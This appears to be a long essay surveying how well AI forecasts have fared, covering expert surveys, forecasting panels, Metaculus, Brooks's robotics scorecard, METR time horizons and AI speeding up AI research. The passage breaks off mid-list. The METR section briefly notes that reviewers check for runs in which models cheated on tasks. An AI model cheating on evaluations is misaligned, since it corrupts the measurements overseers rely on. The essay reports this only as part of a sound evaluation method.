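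According to the paper, the organisers wrongly judged how difficult a task would be for computers by how difficult people find it. Computers could already do mathematics that only very clever people could manage, so the organisers saw no reason why parsing an English sentence, which any child can do, should be harder.

Chess misled researchers in the same way. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says the first AI researchers believed that getting to the essence of great chess would mean reaching the core of human intellect. If they had been right, a date for chess would also have been a date for general intelligence, but Deep Blue won at chess and could do nothing else.

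### Ninety-five predictions

Individual quotations can support almost any story about forecasters, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had two researchers collect every prediction about AI they could find. They found 257 from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which included a date or range for AI's arrival. Stuart Armstrong, who also organised the gradings of Kurzweil, and Kaj Sotala analysed the predictions. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

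The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even without those beyond 2100. Later forecasters agreed with each other no more than earlier ones did. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. One suggested explanation is that this is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will refute the forecast during their career.

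Armstrong's method may have produced some of this clustering. Someone who says "within forty years" may mean that forty years is the limit or the likely figure. Treating the phrase as a range and taking its midpoint gives twenty years, in the middle of the suspicious cluster. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* similarly notes that the midpoint method could place predictions of "about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the people making them probably mean much the same thing.

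Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people date AI to the end of their own lives, just in time to be saved by it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later compared forecasters' ages with the number of years they thought AI would take. If the law held, older people would expect AI much sooner, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, which is practically zero. Kurzweil's dates may still be wishful thinking by a man who wants to live for ever, but forecasters in general don't show this pattern.

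The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached the date, with "expert authority" as a possible entry. The 62 predictions with that entry were counted as expert predictions and the other 33 as non-expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each in both groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about what his coding meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

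Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. The table shows his results alongside AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Predicts AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicts AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
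| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups' predictions clearly differ, although some groups contain only six recent ones. These differences don't show that anyone had special knowledge. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to take up research on it, and that alone could explain why AGI researchers give dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers.

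As MIRI itself pointed out, people who expect AI soon are more likely to make public predictions about it. AI Impacts found that the public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. The predictions also came from a small circle of people. After AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, 65 predictions remained. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of these came from the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews.

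AI Impacts found that the earliest forecasts put AI fewer years away than later ones did. Six predictions from before 1980 all put it less than 30 years away, the median distance for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. The distances hardly changed after that, and predictions from before and after 2000 look much the same.

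### Forecasts that were too slow

Narrower forecasts are easier to check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares dates from a survey of AI researchers with what happened. AI managed some tasks, mostly involving language and code, earlier than the researchers expected. They expected it to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in 2026, and it could do so in 2021. They also expected it to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert in 2026, and it did so in 2022. They were too optimistic about other tasks, expecting AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021. It had done neither when the article appeared.

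More recently, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked forecasts from 2025 against the following 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Some were rough figures from an article he had published in March 2025, projecting existing trends to the end of 2026. He judged about three of those to be on track and three or four too slow. The rest were formal forecasts that he and others made for LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who regularly answer questions about AI.

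| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems with known answers | 32% solved by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by the evaluator METR in human working time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
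| Work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical panelist missed by more than the table shows. His forecast for the length of tasks, six hours by the end of the year, was more accurate. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his range, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. Across all the measures, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts underestimated it less.

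He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On a steady trend, a score takes as long to double from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, but someone who expects it to gain two points every six months would forecast 10%.

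Kurzweil also graded his own forecasts, and did so far too kindly. Todd's scoring is more trustworthy because most of the formal forecasts were numbers with dates, which leave little room for reinterpretation, and because he concludes that he was wrong. But the results in the table aren't independent. Better models raise scores in both mathematics and programming and bring in more revenue, so one unexpected acceleration could account for most of the misses.

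### The Riemann hypothesis

In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that can be done with enough money and effort, such as making chips smaller, and people can predict its timing fairly well. Insight requires a new idea. Their example was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They asked how anyone could predict when that would happen, and warned that dates for AGI would be much less reliable if AGI needed such ideas.

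The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that rank was about 2054. On an expert panel in 2025, a quarter of the members put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040 at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected a solution soon, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

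In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium problem about the equations that govern fluid flow. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the proof to Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Claude has since shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The researchers in the 2024 survey expected the milestone to take about thirty years, but it took less than two. Simon and Newell made the opposite error about a similar milestone in 1957, when they predicted that a computer would discover an important theorem within ten years. On this evidence, experts in 1957 and 2024 were about equally bad at predicting when machines would make mathematical discoveries, and whether they guessed too early or too late depended on how optimistic the field was at the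 time.

The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. On the question about 2040, a panelist who said 81% scores (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04 and one who said 30% scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. Todd's 7% scores 0.86 on his own question. One event can't show that a probability was unreasonable, since things with a 30% chance happen often. The survey's median is harder to defend, because it implied an even chance that the wait would last beyond 2054.

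Hardly anyone correctly predicted when the proof would come, which supports the 2014 paper's warning. But the paper assumed that people would supply the insights. If AI can supply some of the ideas still needed for AGI, they may arrive sooner than the past pace of human research suggests, though their arrival would be no easier to predict.

### Misses by optimists, and Brooks's scorecard

Optimists made mistakes in the same period, though mostly smaller ones. Todd expected the leading AI companies to have yearly revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, and he concedes this may be too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and others, describes AI very rapidly taking over AI research. By Todd's account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. It even underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year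 for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Company heads, whom critics accuse of hype, were modestly too optimistic. Todd suggests that developments they predicted within six months took six to eighteen. That is accurate enough for planning a year ahead. But if the same ratio held over longer periods, something promised in three years could take nine, so a forecast from the short view would fit the decade view instead.

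Robots and vehicles have fallen much further short of optimists' expectations. On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist one of whose companies has sold 55 million cleaning robots, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight. He has graded them every January since and intends to continue until 2050. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and that others would happen "by" a given year or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

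In mid-2026, Brooks settled seven of his predictions ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had written that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he marked himself right. He also marked himself right about two robots he had predicted for no earlier than 2028, one that could help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and one that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. He saw no convincing demonstration of either.

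Brooks's scoring favours him, because a "no earlier than" prediction stays right however late the event happens. If robots first help people out of bed in 2060, his prediction of "no earlier than 2028" will still count as correct. Six of the seven predictions he settled were of this type, and he marked all six right. The seventh, that tourists would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, was wrong. He writes that several of the predictions he marked correct were too optimistic. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars are too optimistic as well. Those predictions are still open, and they once seemed very pessimistic beside Elon Musk's.

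His rules have also become looser. About two years ago he introduced a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but not as promised. His main example is Waymo's taxis, because remote workers can instruct the cars when they get stuck and other workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. He counted such taxis as driverless for the 50-city prediction, which was safe whether or not they counted. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He has left that prediction open, although on an ordinary reading Waymo has already proved it wrong.

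Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over. Newspapers can run such stories whether or not they are true, and deep learning is still the method behind every leading system. Brooks's record is strong evidence that machines that have to work in streets and homes arrive later than forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about software.

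### What the errors have in common

Every forecast of AGI whose date has passed was too early. It could hardly be otherwise, because nobody can show that a forecast was too late until AGI exists. Good's date of 1978 has failed, and a date of 2100 may be just as far off, though nobody can show that yet. The founders' errors were large, since even the latest of their deadlines passed more than twenty years ago. But a count of failed dates can't show that forecasters are generally too optimistic, and it gives no reason to add a standard correction to a date such as 2029.

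Distant forecasts for narrow milestones have the reverse problem, because a median of 2054, for example, can be proved wrong by 2026 only if the milestone arrives early. Short-range forecasts are a fairer test because they can turn out too early or too late within a year or two. That makes the forecasts for the end of 2025 and 2026 the best evidence that people have recently underestimated AI, even if they amount to only one large surprise.

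Most dated forecasts can't be tested. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to grade. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Nobody can have a record of successful AGI forecasts until AGI exists.

Expecting AGI sooner because AI has beaten the forecasts for mathematics repeats part of the founders' reasoning about chess. They took success at one hard intellectual task as a sign that the rest would follow. The comparison is imperfect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that solve mathematics problems also write software and hold conversations. Still, Todd and most other forecasters, including those who underestimated AI's test scores, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP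 or employment by now.

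## What surveys and forecasting panels say

People who publish AI forecasts tend to have strong views, so researchers have also polled larger groups. The latest median dates for human-level AI range from 2030, on a public forecasting site, to 2050, on a panel of AI experts. Much of that difference comes from who answered and how the organisers worded the question.

### Surveys of researchers, 2012 to 2023

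In late 2012 and early 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming no major disruption to science. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that 170 of the 549 people asked (31%) replied, and that their median year for a 50% chance was 2040.

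People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford had a large influence on that figure. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040. The median was 2048 for attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 both for members of the Greek AI association and for the hundred most-cited AI authors. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, and that researchers who work on AGI might be predisposed to expect it early.

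In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed a less selective group. They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 people (21%) replied. They also set a harder milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that respondents gave an even chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061. Walsh asked a nearly identical question in his survey, and the result was the same year for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

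Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when it covered six conferences and journals and offered each participant $50. In 2023, 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the median forecast had moved from 2060 to 2047 in the roughly fourteen months between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

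| Survey | Respondents | Replies | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, mostly AI researchers | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | The same | 2060 |
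| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | The same | 2047 |

The researchers calculated the 2047 figure from the answers of the 1,714 participants who were asked about all tasks. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to those three points. They then averaged the curves year by year, and the average reached 50% in 2047.

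Individual answers varied widely. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He found that among respondents who had named the number of years until an even chance, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years, or from 2030 to 2073.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which surveyed researchers about methods instead of dates. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Most of them would therefore doubt any forecast that relies on more computing power alone.

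### All tasks or all occupations

Another 774 participants in the 2023 survey estimated when every occupation would be "fully automatable", meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for all tasks.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to beat them at every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Yet the same gap appeared in 2016, when the medians were 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations, and in 2022, when they were 2060 and 2164.

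Adamczewski's tables show that the gap exists in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. Half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for set numbers of years.

| Median answer, 2023 | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

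The column for tasks contains a second inconsistency. People asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years, but people asked for a probability gave only 30% for 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got medians of 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057. They weighted the two equally because they didn't know which form of the question gives better forecasts.

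They also suggested reasons for the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have led them to think about the hardest cases. The most common category of job they named, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics, so many respondents apparently expected work like their own to be automated last. Some may also have assumed that "occupations" include physical work and "tasks" don't.

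Part of the gap may exist because "all" is a demanding standard. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. Someone who pictures an occupation that is hard to automate may be thinking of the last 1%.

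Adamczewski found that other writers quote the figure for tasks far more often than the one for occupations. He prefers to combine the two, which gives a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining them keeps people from choosing the date they like, but it averages two contradictory answers. Nobody knows which answer the respondents would have kept if an interviewer had pointed out the contradiction.

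### Panels and forecasting sites

The most careful recent survey comes from LEAP, the panel whose shorter-range forecasts Todd checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, asked the panelists about AGI in April and May 2026. By its definition, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
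- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when that would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a date of 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

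Multiplying by the 80% chance removes the assumption that AGI arrives this century, at least roughly:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The experts' overall probability therefore passes 50% in about 2057. They were forecasting when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, and sceptical panelists might take some years to accept that it does.

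The experts' median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The experts evidently think such a system will still be about twenty years short of AGI, so their late dates for AGI don't come from expecting slow progress in the next few years.

On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, the dates are much earlier. In the second half of 2026, the median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. Half of the probability lay between March 2028 and October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, which has to meet a lower standard, the median was September 2027.

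80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises Metaculus's definition of general AI as both too strict and too loose. One of the definition's four conditions requires general robotic abilities, so a system could do most office work and still fail. But none of the conditions requires a system to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could also pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

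Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, defined AGI by a demanding Turing test. The judges try to expose the machine, which competes with people who have better general knowledge than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a third of these people. In Samotsvety (2023), eight members' forecasts averaged a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2041. Six members had medians between 2034 and 2039, and the other two had medians of 2050 and 2060, which made the average later.

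### How fast the medians move

The table shows how the forecast date has changed for each group that has answered the same question more than once. The 2020 figure for Metaculus comes from 80,000 Hours, which reports that the median was then 50 years away. The later Metaculus figures come from the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), as it stood in February 2025, and from a copy made in October 2025.

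| Group and milestone | Period | Median date | Drift per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, all tasks | 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | 2 months earlier |
| Researchers, all tasks | 2022 to 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | 11 years earlier |
| Researchers, all occupations | 2016 to 2022 | 2136 to 2164 | 5 years later |
| Researchers, all occupations | 2022 to 2023 | 2164 to 2116 | 41 years earlier |
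| Metaculus, general AI | 2020 to February 2025 | About 2070 to April 2030 | 9 years earlier |
| Metaculus, general AI | February to October 2025 | April 2030 to October 2033 | 5 years later |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2025 to second half of 2026 | October 2033 to November 2030 | 3 to 4 years earlier |

None of these groups has kept AGI a constant number of years away, which would mean pushing its date back by one year every calendar year. The researchers' date for AI that can do all tasks was nearly as fixed as Kurzweil's for six years, and then it jumped. Metaculus forecasters pushed their date back by three and a half years during 2025, then reversed most of that change within a year.

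Müller and Bostrom's median doesn't belong in the table. Grace's team asked different people about a harder milestone, so the gap between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and Grace's 2061 isn't good evidence that forecasts moved later.

Even the researcher surveys reached mostly different people each time, so the median might have changed because different people replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) partly addresses this by reporting the answers of some 2016 respondents who were asked again in late 2019. Their median moved from 2062 to 2076, or about four years later for each year that passed, though the sample was so small that this could be chance. The newly recruited researchers gave dates similar to those from 2016. So there is no sign that researchers' dates were getting steadily earlier before ChatGPT.

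The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel for an AGI date only once, but it has asked a related question twice. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 8 means an impact comparable to electricity's and 9 to agriculture's. Among people who answered both times, the average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

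Well-known individual forecasters have also moved their dates in the same direction. FutureSearch (2026), a company that tracked these dates, found that only Todd moved his earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users all saw the same new models and read the same news, so their shift towards earlier dates shouldn't count as several separate confirmations. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, but the methods are less independent than that suggests. When Samotsvety raised its probabilities in January 2023, for example, it cited its members' time with the latest systems and Microsoft's talks about investing in OpenAI. The common shift is still useful as a sign that events surprised nearly everyone in the same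 direction.

Past shifts toward earlier dates also don't justify moving the dates earlier again. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year has reason to choose it now, and the people who moved their dates earlier in early 2025 would have been wrong to assume that the trend would continue.

### Who answers

The makeup of a survey group can affect its forecast more than its members' expertise does. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks within 30 years, while those from North America said 74 years. Citation counts and years in the field made no clear difference. In 2023, respondents from Asia still gave dates 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a survey that reached more of them would have had an earlier median even if no one's forecast had changed.

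Volunteers are the extreme case. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey had 421 participants, most of whom had seen it on X or in a newsletter about AI. Grace's respondents gave a date 17 years later for a milestone that differs mainly by including physical work. They also answered two years earlier, which may explain part of the gap, but many of the volunteers presumably signed up because they already expected AI to matter soon.

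To guard against this, Grace's team described the subject only vaguely in its invitations. In 2016 it found that respondents and non-respondents differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country. It couldn't compare their opinions about AI, where a difference would matter most.

The conditions attached to a question can also change the forecast date. Respondents to the question about all tasks had to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the panel's date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Samotsvety's forecasters made no such assumption, and thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if there were no conflict over Taiwan.

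For these reasons alone, the surveys are poor evidence of when AGI will arrive, and most of these groups have also badly underestimated recent progress. The surveys are much better evidence of how much informed people disagree. On Adamczewski's combined measure, a quarter of the 2023 respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. We can therefore tell very little about the date someone expects from the fact that they publish AI research.

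No group polled in 2026 has a median about ten years away. Metaculus came closest in October 2025, when its date was eight years away. Samotsvety's date of 2041 is now just within the decade view, but that forecast is nearly four years old. The two main forecasts of 2026 fall on either side of the end of 2036. Metaculus users think there is about a 75% chance that general AI will have arrived by then, while the institute's experts put the chance of AGI below 20%. Weighting the two groups equally would give a median of around 2039, but neither group expects AGI then, and they define it differently.

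## Trends in what AI can do, and the case for sooner

Forecasters who expect transformative AI within a few years mostly start from measurements of what AI can already do. The best known is the task time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. By November 2026 the best models could do software tasks that take a person about a week, and that length was doubling every three or four months. Some forecasters extend this trend, account for the help AI gives to AI research, and conclude that AI could take over the research in 2027.

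### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Each AI model then tries every task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

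METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, which gives the chance of success on a task from its length:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

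METR (2026) pointed out that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so if a model improves only on the hardest tasks, the curve gets flatter and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model does no worse on any task.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR once put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would have been quicker.

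### The newest measurements

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
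| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised GPT-5's figure. The intervals widen because there are few long tasks, and of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

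In November, METR published an update that used much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

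Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, had expected slower progress. In January 2026 her median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was halfway to that median, as she acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is near the top of her range.

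The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. With the 228 tasks, METR got 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days counting only from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. The older set gave 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a goal) and could keep doing so only until it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so there is no sign of that slowdown yet.

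Two reanalyses suggest that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. He couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

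Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably explains some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025, but it can't explain the growth since then.

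This extension of the trend assumes a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, in November 2026, with a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000. A month-long task is 4.2 times as long as a week-long one, or 2.1 doublings away. A year-long task is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Month-long task | Year-long task |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest) | July 2027 | July 2028 |
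| 196 days (2019 to 2025) | End of 2027 | November 2029 |

Even with the slower doubling time, AI would succeed at half of year-long software tasks before 2030. People who accept these figures and still expect AGI in the late 2030s must think that the trend will slow sharply or that AGI requires abilities these tasks don't measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single set of tasks stops being useful once the best models can do nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests on one scale. Epoch AI jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models that took different tests.

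In the 11 November 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its index, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. A week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. Nobody knows what score AGI would get, so the index is better for measuring the pace of progress than for predicting when AGI will arrive.

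METR used Anthropic's version of the index to study whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on tests, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

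METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

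AI's estimated contribution depends heavily on which figure is used. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If progress is 1.4 times as fast, the same share gives about 1.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily choose between the figures. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

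### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, turns such measurements into dates. The model it published in December 2025 tracks effective compute, which combines computing power with better software. It has three main milestones:

- An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
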